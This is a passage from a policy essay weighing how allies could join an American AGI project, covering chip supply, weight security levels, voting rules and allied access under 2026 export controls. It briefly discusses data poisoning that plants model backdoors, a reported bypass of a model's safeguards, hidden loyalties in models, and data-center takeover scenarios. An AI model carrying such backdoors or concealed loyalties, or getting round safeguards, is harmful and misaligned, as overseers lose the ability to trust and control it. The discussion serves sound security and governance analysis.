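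**A rival allied project.** Belfield describes how allies might carry out the last threat on MacAskill's list, building a rival project. European money would form its core. The Netherlands and East Asia would supply the chips, Britain and Canada the researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia the electricity. He calls this very much a second-best choice for the allies, who would rather join an American project, but he thinks it could compete with a US-only project if the allies kept their resources for themselves.

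A rival allied project would face larger gaps than this list suggests. Even €20 billion a year would be less than a fifth of a Manhattan-sized budget. The allies would have to replace Nvidia's designs or find a way to keep buying them from the United States after defying it. Most of the leading AI companies, which have experience with very large training runs, are also American. One government can hold back EUV machines by itself, but a rival project would need most of the allies to act together, including those that rely on American troops.

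MacAskill's precedent is Airbus, which France, Germany, Spain and Britain created partly to prevent an American monopoly in airliners. Airbus now has the larger share of the market, but it was founded in 1970 and took until 2003 to deliver more aircraft in a year than Boeing. The precedent is therefore encouraging only if the allies have decades to catch up. If AGI is only a few years away, they would have to start before they knew whether Washington would exclude them.

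MacAskill argues that allies' threats may not need to be very credible to work if the allies ask for little and the United States keeps control of most decisions. The United States can probably keep allies out of an AGI project now without losing its chip supply. That becomes less certain the more its allies believe the project will succeed, because they would then take greater risks to join.

### Pax Silica

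The United States is already trying to secure inputs from its allies without sharing control of AI. Pax Silica is a State Department initiative on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its founding declaration on 12 December 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025).

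Pax Silica has grown quickly. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August. By then, 35 countries had signed a separate statement about access to AI. The European Union signed the Pax Silica declaration in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The Atlantic Council reports that the Netherlands attended the founding summit but chose not to sign individually, despite continued American requests. Philstar's *Pax Silica* (2026) noted in October that Taiwan takes part without having signed.

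Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who created Pax Silica, was a member of the USCC in 2024, when it proposed the AGI program. The commissioners left open the question about allies, and Pax Silica suggests one answer, in which allies supply the materials and equipment while American companies build the AI. Helberg's aim "to make America the arsenal of AI in this century", quoted in Mother Jones, fits this reading, but he has not presented Pax Silica as part of an AGI project.

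Allies mostly get investment and better access to American products. The declaration's signatories agree to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. American officials also help members buy US AI systems. According to an Atlantic Council analysis, foreign companies appear to be ineligible for the consortia in the American program for exporting AI. The declaration gives members no say over what American laboratories train or release.

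Pax Silica also gives the United States few firm rights. Its declaration is not binding, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* points out that it introduces no new policies on semiconductors. No signatory has to deliver a certain number of machines or chips, or put American orders first in a crisis. The Strategist's *Pax Silica can reshape supply chains for greater economic security* warns that without a clear division of roles, Pax Silica could become a forum that "discusses everything and delivers little".

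The money is also small. The State Department announced a $250 million fund in March 2026, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still described it as proposed in December. The four American companies spend $250 million in three hours. At least three members have promised money from their sovereign wealth funds, which may matter more. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates bring capital and energy, but neither is a democracy, so Belfield's partnership would not include them.

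In November ten members signed a further declaration in San Francisco. They agreed that protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure is a shared task, and resolved to set up working groups. The signatories listed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) do not include the Netherlands or Taiwan, so the countries that control the two tightest bottlenecks in the chip supply have made the fewest promises. According to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), the working groups were still proposals when the meeting ended, though members discussed what they could deliver within six months.

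In ordinary conditions the United States may not need a joint project to get its chips. ASML and TSMC want to sell, and Wei told investors in October that he had no intention of leaving business to competitors. Pax Silica also gives governments a way to resolve problems with each other. Supply would be most at risk if allies came to believe that their exports were helping the United States dominate them, and a promise to "endeavor" would then do little to keep them exporting.

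The United States could go further than Pax Silica without offering full membership by signing binding supply agreements with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and, through some suitable channel, Taiwan. It could offer large advance orders, protection for the factories and guaranteed access to the resulting AI in return for priority deliveries. If the allies accepted, the need for chips would no longer be a reason to give them a vote, and the case for a joint project would have to rest on safety, legitimacy and the prevention of abuse. If they refused to sign without a vote, Washington would learn, preferably before it started building, that it had to share control of the project to secure those deliveries.

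## Keeping the work secure with more partners

Including allies would bring more people, companies and governments close to the project's secrets. Belfield ranks a national project as the most secure option and accepts this as a serious objection to his own proposal. The weight of the objection depends on what the project has to protect and how many copies of it exist.

### What the project has to protect

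The most obvious target for theft is the file of model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that a thief who has this file needs only the model's architecture (its internal layout) and enough chips to run the model.

Model weights are harder to steal because the files are so large. The weights of a leading model already took up terabytes in 2024. If a device limited outgoing traffic to 100 kilobytes a second, a 2-terabyte file would take more than seven months to leave the building. File size doesn't protect know-how, because an engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and many more people need to know it than need to read the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written with security staff from AI companies, therefore also covers research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model.

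The project must also prevent tampering with the data, code and chips used in the training run. Poisoned data could give the finished model a backdoor, a hidden behavior that an attacker can trigger later. Thiergart and colleagues propose isolating outside data until software and human reviewers have checked it, but they admit that the best available checks are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. A partner that supplies data or hardware could therefore let in an attack even if it has no access to the model's weights.

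RAND's five security levels cover only the theft of weights. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | What it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
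| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, software that makes the weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of defense |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of defense |

Whether a project needs SL4 or SL5 depends mainly on how badly a state wants the weights. Leading agencies can run more than a hundred standard operations a year, but even the most capable states run only a handful of top-priority ones. A project to build AGI would probably be the target of a top-priority operation, so it would need SL5.

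### How well companies protect their models now

Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached SL3, but *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside assessment from 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly that level. Citing Anthropic's own risk report from February, it says the company has one SL4 measure, which lets only approved programs run. Anthropic also limits outgoing data, but it does this through its network, while SL4 requires hardware limits. OpenAI has published less about its security measures.

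The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk, gave a lower personal estimate, with most leading developers finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. Companies do not publicly state their level, so outsiders can't tell which estimate is more accurate.

An incident in April 2026 also suggests that SL3 is a generous rating. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. The account does not mention stolen weights, but the group got in through a partner, and an American project built on contracts would have many partners.

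RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was then impossible to achieve. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be capable of it by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. Secure buildings and chips take years to prepare, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that companies can vet their staff well enough without the government. A project that started next year would therefore probably spend its first years below the security level it needed, with or without allies.

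### Fuchs and the American spies

The case for going alone is that every new partner adds people whom a hostile intelligence service could recruit. An allied government would send researchers and want briefings for its ministers and their advisers, and its companies would bring engineers and suppliers. RAND lists bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate among 38 methods of attack, and the experts it interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

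Klaus Fuchs is the standard example of a spy who got in through a partner. He was a German refugee turned British citizen who came to Los Alamos with the British mission. American officials had relied on Britain's assurance that it had vetted its scientists. Belfield calls him perhaps the most important of the Manhattan Project's spies. If the United States had kept the British out, Fuchs would not have been at Los Alamos.

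But Theodore Hall, an American physicist, and David Greenglass, an American soldier who worked as a machinist, also passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. A rule that admitted only American citizens would have kept out Fuchs but not Hall or Greenglass. All three men sympathized with communism, which would have been a better warning sign than their nationality.

Supporters of a national project can reply that the British team at Los Alamos had only about two dozen members but included the most damaging spy, while the Americans there numbered in the thousands. One case is weak evidence of how often allied scientists spy, but it does show the danger of accepting another government's vetting without checking it.

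### How the risk grows with copies and people

The risk of theft grows with the number of sites that hold a full copy of the weights. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each site has a 5 percent chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* sites keep their copies safe that year is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

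| Arrangement | Full copies | Yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Joint project with a single American site | 1 | 5% |
| National project with copies at five company sites | 5 | 23% |
| Joint project with a copy in each of eight countries | 8 | 34% |

On these assumptions, a joint project with one site would be safer than a national project with five. Eight sites would together be as safe as one only if each cut its risk to about 0.6 percent. Adding one careless member could also raise the risk more than adding several careful ones. One site with a 5 percent risk and another with a 20 percent risk have a combined risk of 24 percent, slightly more than five sites at 5 percent each.

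The same calculation applies to people. If each person who could copy the weights had a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing them in a given year, the risk of theft that year would be 3 percent with 30 people and 26 percent with 300. Some of RAND's experts insisted on limiting access to the "low tens" of people, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable. Software that lets researchers work with a model without being able to copy it would ease the problem, because the project could then have a large staff while few people could steal the weights.

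The number of member states doesn't directly enter either calculation, but it matters if each member wants its own copy or its own people present.

Real sites would not be independent. They would probably use the same chips and software, so one undiscovered flaw could let a thief into all of them. If each of eight sites had a 5 percent risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft would be between 5 percent, if all the sites were always breached together, and 40 percent, if no two ever were. The risk at each site could also change. A thief with a limited budget might attack only the weakest site, which would lower the risk at the others, while moving copies between sites would create new opportunities to intercept them.

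### Three ways to include allies safely

**American sites under American rules.** Belfield's plan would keep the clusters on American soil, with US agencies guarding them and vetting the staff. This could limit the model to a single copy. But information could still leak, since RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. A visiting researcher could also leave knowing how the model was trained.

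The plan becomes harder to follow once the model is finished. Belfield suggests that members could use the model over a network. He also suggests that the project could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which would get faster responses by running the model locally. This would move the project from the top row of the table toward the bottom one. He proposes monitoring the license holders to prevent copying, but a host government could still order a local company to hand over the file. Network access avoids this problem, though a user could collect the model's answers and train an imitation on them.

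**Existing alliances.** The United States shares highly sensitive intelligence with the other Five Eyes countries (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and develops military technology with Britain and Australia under the AUKUS pact. Belfield argues that these allies have maintained deep trust with the US government by reassuring it about their security, and that an AI project could use similar security rules.

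The record is encouraging but covers only some of the countries that matter. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which supply most of the critical chips and machines, belong to neither group. Even within the Five Eyes, a Canadian naval officer, Jeffrey Delisle, sold the partners' intelligence to Russia until his arrest in 2012. The partnership survived, partly because a leaked document usually reveals only part of what an agency knows, but a single theft of the weights could give away the whole model.

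**Splitting the encrypted weights.** In his plan for Forethought, MacAskill proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founding member a part, using a method such as Shamir's secret sharing. This method hides a secret number in a curve and gives each member one point on it. If the designers choose a curve that takes five points to determine, any five members can reconstruct the secret, but four together learn nothing about it. Because the weights file is so large, a project could instead split the short key that decrypts it.

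Splitting protects stored weights very well. If any five of the nine founding members can unlock the file, and each member's part has an independent 5 percent chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that a thief collects enough parts that year is about 1 in 30,000. Requiring all nine parts would make theft even less likely, but then one lost part or one unwilling government would lock everyone out.

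The protection ends when someone uses the model, because the chips have to work with the actual weights. Every site that runs the model needs the weights in usable form, so a spy would attack one of those sites instead of the stored parts. Thiergart and colleagues propose chips that decrypt the weights only inside the processor, but current commercial chips do not fully meet the proposal's requirements.

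MacAskill's plan also places half the computing power outside the United States, which is hard to reconcile with the draft SL5 standard. Thiergart and colleagues would confine each group of machines that handles weights to a single building and require large transfers between buildings to travel on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this could rule out spreading one training run across distant sites. The project could train the model in one country and run it in others, but each of those countries would then hold a usable copy of it.

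### What strict security does to staff

SL4 and SL5 would be a shock to people used to working at a technology company. Belfield describes conditions at many government facilities, where investigators ask about staff members' finances, drug use and sexual preferences. Employees may need permission to attend a conference abroad. They work in cramped, windowless rooms that can get hot, leave their phones outside and may have to do without Slack or Zoom. American vetting also covers foreign contacts, dual citizenship and mental health, according to RAND's guide. Having close family in a hostile state can disqualify someone, because that state could threaten those relatives. This could exclude many of the Chinese researchers now working in American laboratories.

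Research would also slow down. Under the draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues, only code that has passed testing and carries an approved digital signature may run on machines that hold the model's weights, so researchers could not try new ideas on the model immediately. Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the delay by letting AI models run research experiments on a separate part of the secure network. Secrecy also has a political drawback, since it makes a project harder for legislators and the public to check.

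Belfield expects severe effects on hiring, retention and research speed, but gives no figures. For illustration, suppose strict security slows research by a fifth and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 23 to 5 percent. The project would lose 2.4 months of progress a year to the slowdown. If the American lead is eight months and a theft would erase it, the extra security would preserve an average of 1.4 months of that lead a year. A government that cared only about its lead might therefore choose looser rules, but one that also feared terrorists or criminals getting the model would accept the delay.

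Companies are unlikely to impose these rules on themselves. According to Belfield, a US company is not allowed to discriminate against noncitizens unless the government requires it to, and a developer would move to SL4 or SL5 only if its competitors had to do so too. A joint project also could not simply reject everyone without an American passport. Thiergart and colleagues list how to screen non-US citizens and foreign offices to an equivalent standard as an open question. To avoid repeating the mistake the Americans made with Fuchs, members would have to agree on the answer before the first allied researcher arrived.

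### One protected project or several

Some people want to merge the companies into one project because the government could then guard it more closely. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts that a single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money and government help to defend them. But it might also provoke earlier and more serious attacks, and a very large project could have as many people and buildings to protect as several small ones. The paper concludes that merging would make the model weights harder to steal but give China more reason to try, so the overall effect on security is unclear. Merging is more likely to improve security against less capable attackers.

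At the earlier figure of a 5 percent chance of theft per site each year, three separate projects with one site each would have a 14 percent chance of at least one theft in a year. Merging them into one site would reduce this to 5 percent, but the benefit would disappear if the merger attracted enough additional attacks to nearly triple the risk at that site.

The government could also protect several projects without merging them. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to develop the necessary hardware, software, buildings and vetting for both government and industry. A separate RAND report describes ways to make companies comply, including government-enforced standards for high-risk developers and a consortium that certifies its members.

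Some security measures are easier to extend to several companies than others. Once engineers have designed a secure chip or building, every developer can use the design. But guards, background checks and counterintelligence officers cost roughly as much at the third site as at the first, and trained people are scarce. So the government could probably protect two or three companies to a high standard if it were willing to pay, but not a dozen. If it protected those few this well, the need for security would no longer be a strong reason to take them over.

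Under any arrangement, the government could look for early signs of trouble by tracking how many full copies of the weights exist, how many people can read them, and how many researchers leave or turn down jobs because of the rules. If the number of copies and the number of people who can read them both rise every time a partner asks for an exception, the project is losing the protection it promised when the partners joined.

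## Dividing votes, access and benefits

A country that joins an AI project will want to know how much say it will have, whether its agencies and companies can use the models, and what it will earn if the project makes money. A partner can have one of these without the others. Under the Quebec Agreement, Britain had a formal veto over the use of the atomic bomb but little access to the plants that made its explosive material. Similarly, a shareholder in an AI company can receive profits without having access to the model weights. A founding agreement has to settle all three questions, and governments have tried several ways of doing so in other fields.

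### Four existing models

NATO's nuclear arrangements are an example of consultation under US command. The United States keeps nuclear bombs in several European countries, whose aircraft would drop some of them in a war. American forces guard the bombs, and nobody can use them without the American president's authorization. The allies discuss policy in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, which is also supposed to approve any nuclear mission beforehand. But under guidelines from 1962, the United States consults its allies on nuclear use only if time and circumstances permit. In an AI project on this model, allies would host data centers, receive briefings and comment on plans, and the United States would decide. This would allow quick decisions, and an American president could easily be persuaded to accept it. Its weakness is that the United States would also judge whether there was time to consult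 its allies, even when it was in a hurry to act.

The F-35 fighter program gave partners influence according to what they paid. Eight countries joined the United States at three levels. Britain was the only first-level partner and contributed about $2 billion to development. At the second level, Italy paid about $1 billion and the Netherlands $800 million. At the third, Turkey, Canada, Australia, Norway and Denmark paid roughly $100 million to $200 million each. Higher-level partners had more staff in the program office and more influence over what the aircraft should do, but the Pentagon ran the program.

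No partner in the F-35 program had a guaranteed share of the work. Companies had to compete for it, and British ones did very well. They make about 15 percent of each aircraft by value, although Britain planned to buy only 138 of more than 3,000. But in 2009 the program office confirmed that no partner, not even Britain, would get the software's source code, despite their financial contributions. Model weights would be at least as sensitive as that code, so an AI project run this way might offer allies plenty of contracts but no copy of the model.

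The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 program in July 2019, within days of Turkey taking delivery of a Russian air defense system that American officials feared would help Russia learn to detect the aircraft. Turkey had planned to buy 100 F-35s and never received one. The Pentagon expected Turkish companies, which made more than 900 parts, to lose about $9 billion in future work, and expected to spend $500 million to $600 million moving that work elsewhere. Expelling a partner was therefore expensive for the United States but feasible. An AI project could expel a member just as quickly, but that member's researchers would take home what they had learned.

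Belfield gives the F-35 program's R&D cost as $400 billion, but that is roughly the cost of developing and buying the aircraft. The US Government Accountability Office reported that the 2012 cost baseline was about $396 billion for the whole acquisition, including nearly 2,500 aircraft for the American forces. Development accounted for about $55 billion of that, so Belfield's figure is about seven times too high for R&D. The partners together contributed around $4.6 billion to development, less than a tenth of its cost. The program did go over budget. In 2001 the Pentagon had expected to pay $233 billion for almost 2,900 aircraft, so by 2012 the cost per aircraft had doubled.

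Intelsat, which MacAskill takes as his model, tied votes to investment. It began in 1964 as a consortium to build and run communications satellites. The American member was Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose. Comsat started with 61 percent of the shares and managed the system. Important decisions required votes equal to the largest member's share plus another 12.5 percentage points, so Comsat needed support from European or other members.

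The 1964 agreement was temporary. Under the permanent one, which took effect in 1973, shares followed each country's use of the satellites, and no member could normally cast more than 40 percent of the votes. The board could pass a measure with two-thirds of the votes, if they came from at least four members, or with the agreement of all but three members regardless of their shares. The United States lost its majority because other countries increased their use of the satellites, and by the late 1990s the US share, held by Comsat, was only about a fifth. In an AI project, the leading member's share might instead grow if its advantage over the others did.

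CERN, the European physics laboratory, gives each member country one vote on its council, regardless of how much it pays. Members pay according to national income, so Germany covers about a fifth of the budget and the smallest members well under 1 percent. Most decisions need a simple majority, though the council tries to get close to unanimity. The United States, which is not a member, contributed $531 million to CERN's largest accelerator without getting a vote. CERN's founding convention also rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available, which an AI project that has to keep its weights secret could not do.

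### What a share of the votes is worth

Suppose the United States holds 60 percent of the votes in a joint project, and four partners hold 15, 10, 10 and 5 percent. The partners' influence depends heavily on the voting rule.

| Rule | Partners the US must win over | Partners who can block a US proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of shares | None | None |
| Two-thirds of shares | One of the three larger partners | The three larger partners together |
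| Intelsat's 1964 rule | The largest partner, or any two of the others | The largest partner and any two others |
| Two-thirds of shares and two-thirds of members | Any three | Any two |
| One country, one vote | Any two | Any three |
| Consensus | All four | Any one |

Under a simple majority, the United States can pass any proposal with its own 60 percent of the vote, so the partners contribute money but can only advise. Under the two-thirds rule, it needs another 6.7 points, which any of the three larger partners can supply. Those three together hold 35 percent, just enough to block a proposal if they all vote against it. The United States can block any proposal alone under every rule in the table except one country, one vote, where three partners could outvote it.

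Under the two-thirds rule, the smallest partner's 5 percent of the votes can never change the outcome. Together with the United States it has only 65 percent, and once a larger partner joins them its votes are no longer needed. The Shapley-Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power, takes every possible order in which members could add their votes and counts how often each member turns a losing group into a winning one. The United States does so in 75 percent of the orders, the smallest partner in none, and each of the three larger partners in 8.3 percent, whether it holds 15 percent of the votes or 10.

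If a decision also requires two-thirds of the members, here four of the five, the American score falls to 40 percent and each partner has 15 percent, whatever its share. So a small ally should care more about a requirement like this than about a few extra points of equity. The index doesn't measure pressure outside the meeting, though, and a partner that relies on American troops may not feel free to use its vote.

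### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

In his plan for Forethought, MacAskill gives the nine founding members two-thirds of the equity and most of the power.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 percent | Yes |
| The eight other founders (the rest of the Five Eyes, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea) | 15 percent together | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10 percent, half of it split equally and half by population | Unclear |
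| Later investors | 23 percent, sold in stages | Governments only |

A country outside the project is in good standing if it trains no model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission and has not attacked a member. Besides holding equity, it can buy limited access to the project's models and trade in AI products, and the members promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries not in good standing get none of this and lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill admits that the founding group leaves out most of humanity, but thinks the United States would not agree to a plan that gave it less influence.

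The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, so it could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). These major decisions include choosing the company, deploying a model, releasing weights, and limiting what values developers give the AI.

The draft treaty attached to the plan leaves out the condition about founders, which may be an oversight but would matter a great deal. Companies can own equity but cannot vote. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the 10 percent for outside countries carried no votes, only the founders would vote. The United States would then have 52 of 67 votes, or 78 percent, and could make even major decisions alone. If the clause were instead read to require two-thirds of all equity, the United States would need almost every other founder, because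 all nine together hold only 67 percent, and nearly every founder would have a veto.

Board seats have a similar problem, because only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment get one. If the eight allied founders split their 15 percent equally, each would have almost 2 percent and a seat. If they split it by the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2 percent and the Netherlands, the only country that makes EUV machines, would have just under 1 percent, so neither would get a seat.

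The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise do, and the organization would own the resulting models. It could later pass the commercial rights to companies, but only by a major decision. Members would forbid training runs outside the project that used more than 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times the compute used to train GPT-4, unless the project approved them and checked that the models could not do much to automate AI research. A company that failed to win the contract would have to give up frontier work, so the losing American companies would probably be the plan's strongest opponents in Congress.

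Members would share profits in proportion to their investment. Countries in good standing would apparently receive their 10 percent without paying for it, so the investors would have to cover its cost. For an Apollo-sized project at $244 billion a year, the United States would pay about $141 billion, the eight other founders $41 billion together and later investors $62 billion. The eight founders would pay less than half of what they would at equal shares of GDP, but they would also get fewer votes. The rest of the world would benefit little unless the project became enormously profitable. If it earned $100 billion in a year, the outside countries' 10 percent would come to a little over a dollar per person.

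The leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centers, including the half on American soil. MacAskill also proposes that the allied founders form a coalition before approaching Washington, so that they can bargain as a group. The arrangement would be temporary, like Intelsat's first agreement, and members would negotiate a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members other than the United States gained from negotiating its permanent agreement, but allies might well lose from negotiating theirs if the United States controlled most of the world's useful AI by then.

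### Bostrom's shareholders

Bostrom's alternative, which he calls open global investment, needs no new organization. One or more companies develop AGI under the laws of their home country, probably the United States, and foreigners take part by buying shares. Individuals, pension funds, charities and foreign governments, including rival ones, could all invest, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. The world is already close to this arrangement, and Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 brought it closer by letting any investor with access to American markets buy shares in the company.

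This model can also separate profits from control. As an illustration, Bostrom suggests three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Everyone could buy the first class, while the company might reserve the others for citizens of countries that accept common rules on responsible AI, or for its founders. He also wants the American government to promise not to nationalize the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. By contrast, plans now before Congress would have the government take equity stakes.

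Shares belong mostly to the rich, but Bostrom argues that US ownership of the project would be even more unequal worldwide. He uses the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the ownership of stocks worldwide. If the United States owned the whole project and every American had an equal part, it would be about 0.96, because more than 95% of the world's people would have nothing. The comparison is fair for money but less convincing for control, because a few fund managers cast many of the votes for ordinary investors, as Bostrom acknowledges, and founders with 1,000 votes a share could ignore everyone else.

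Bostrom trusts this model mainly because courts, investors and governments have long experience of protecting property, whereas a treaty organization for AGI would be new and untested. Foreign shareholders would also have powerful American shareholders on their side in any dispute over ownership. But Bostrom accepts that the home government might limit foreign sales of the best systems on security grounds, and he expects rivals such as China to keep their own projects for that reason. A Dutch pension fund could then own part of an AI company whose best model no one in the Netherlands was allowed to use.

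### Allied access in 2026

This became a real issue in June 2026, just after Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the company told the government.

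On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, according to the letter as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Export law also counts showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered foreigners living in America and the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed this that evening. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

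The order exempted no ally. The European Union had obtained an offer of access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic had given an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to 200 institutions in 15 countries, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026), so foreign organizations had some reason to expect better treatment. The order also affected the US government. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that some analysts at the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, though they may have kept older versions.

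| Date in 2026 | American decision or release | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | License required for all foreign persons | Nobody, because Anthropic disabled both |
| 26 June | Listed organizations and Anthropic's staff exempted for Mythos 5 | A set of approved US organizations |
| 30 June | License requirement withdrawn for both models | The public from 1 July (Fable 5); selected partners (Mythos 5) |
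| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 released | Approved US organizations |

The letter of 26 June restored access first to American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Their foreign employees could use Mythos 5 again, but allied governments could not. Lutnick also kept the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the license requirement four days later, but Anthropic was still trying to extend Mythos 5 to more partners and could only hope that these would include foreign ones (ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*).

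Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation, section 744.22(b), lets the Commerce Department require licenses when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm considers it unprecedented to use these powers against every foreigner in the world. The department had also held, in three opinions published from 2009 to 2014, that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have had it. A customer with employees in Canada went to court over the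 order.

The legal doubt matters to any future member of a joint project. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of these models stay in the United States and only access to them crosses the border. Members of Belfield's partnership could use its models in the same way. If the department's reading of the law is right, one official could cut off such a member's access by letter. A copy of the weights in the ally's own country would be much harder to cut off but also easier to steal, so negotiators will have to trade reliable access against security.

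Washington had a reasonable case for what it did. It had no treaty covering these models, so it broke no formal promise. It feared that a powerful hacking tool was loose, acted as governments do in an emergency, and reversed itself in under three weeks. An official told reporters that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Anthropic disputed the emergency, saying that other public models could find the same minor flaws, but it had an obvious interest in saying so. The restrictions still drew a damaging reaction abroad. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter against them within a week.

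The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a better example of how well access lasts in ordinary times. Since 2023 it has tested leading American models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies, checking, for instance, whether the models can help with cyberattacks. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, but in September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first.

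British officials suspected that Washington was behind this. Politico later reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US government test new models before they shared them with AISI (cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). An administration official called this standing policy for American companies. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to some of the most capable models, and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The EU's cybersecurity agency did not have Mythos 5.1 either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The article also quotes a British policy analyst who thinks it "unserious" to rely on AISI's access beyond the next two years.

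That prediction may be too gloomy, since the reported policy is about who tests first and would still let Britain test second. But Britain is one of the United States' closest allies, and its testers are among the best. If its access can shrink after a White House request, a country with less to offer should expect worse. A useful treaty clause would set a deadline, such as giving allied testers every model within 30 days of American testers and always before release. Members could then see at once if the United States missed it.

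### If the United States ignored the agreement

Skeptics of a joint project can further argue that a government with far better AI than anyone else might no longer need its partners' chips, money or goodwill, and that no treaty would then bind it. MacAskill designed the shared switches and split weights partly for the case in which the United States creates AGI and then takes over all the data centers.

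A formal vote would not help much in that case. Enforcing the agreement is one of MacAskill's major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any action against itself with its 52 percent. The switches are valuable because a founder could use them without winning a vote. But American troops could surround the half of the data centers that are on American soil, and engineers with physical control of a building would eventually find a way around a switch. The switches would work best against a takeover that the other founders saw coming.

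They also create a new danger, because a founder might shut everything down by mistake or to extract a concession. If each of the nine founders could do so alone, and each had a 2 percent chance per year of doing it, the project would face a 17 percent chance of a shutdown every year. Requiring any two founders to act together would reduce this to just over 1 percent, if their decisions were independent, but would also slow the response to a real takeover.

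MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches. A footnote to the plan in Forethought's newsletter describes a milder version, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden. Each founder would own a fixed share of the chips and could destroy only its own. Washington would find this easier to accept because nobody else could turn off its share. For the same reason, it is a weaker threat. If the allies destroyed every chip on their territory, the Americans would still have half the project's computing power, along with any weights already running there.

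Splitting the weights has a similar limit. Once six of the nine founders had agreed to decrypt a model for use in an American data center, the United States could refuse to re-encrypt it. The draft treaty also calls for limits on the AI's values to prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person. A model without such loyalties might refuse to help with a takeover. But the other founders would need their own way to check for them, and developers cannot yet reliably detect a loyalty that someone has deliberately hidden.

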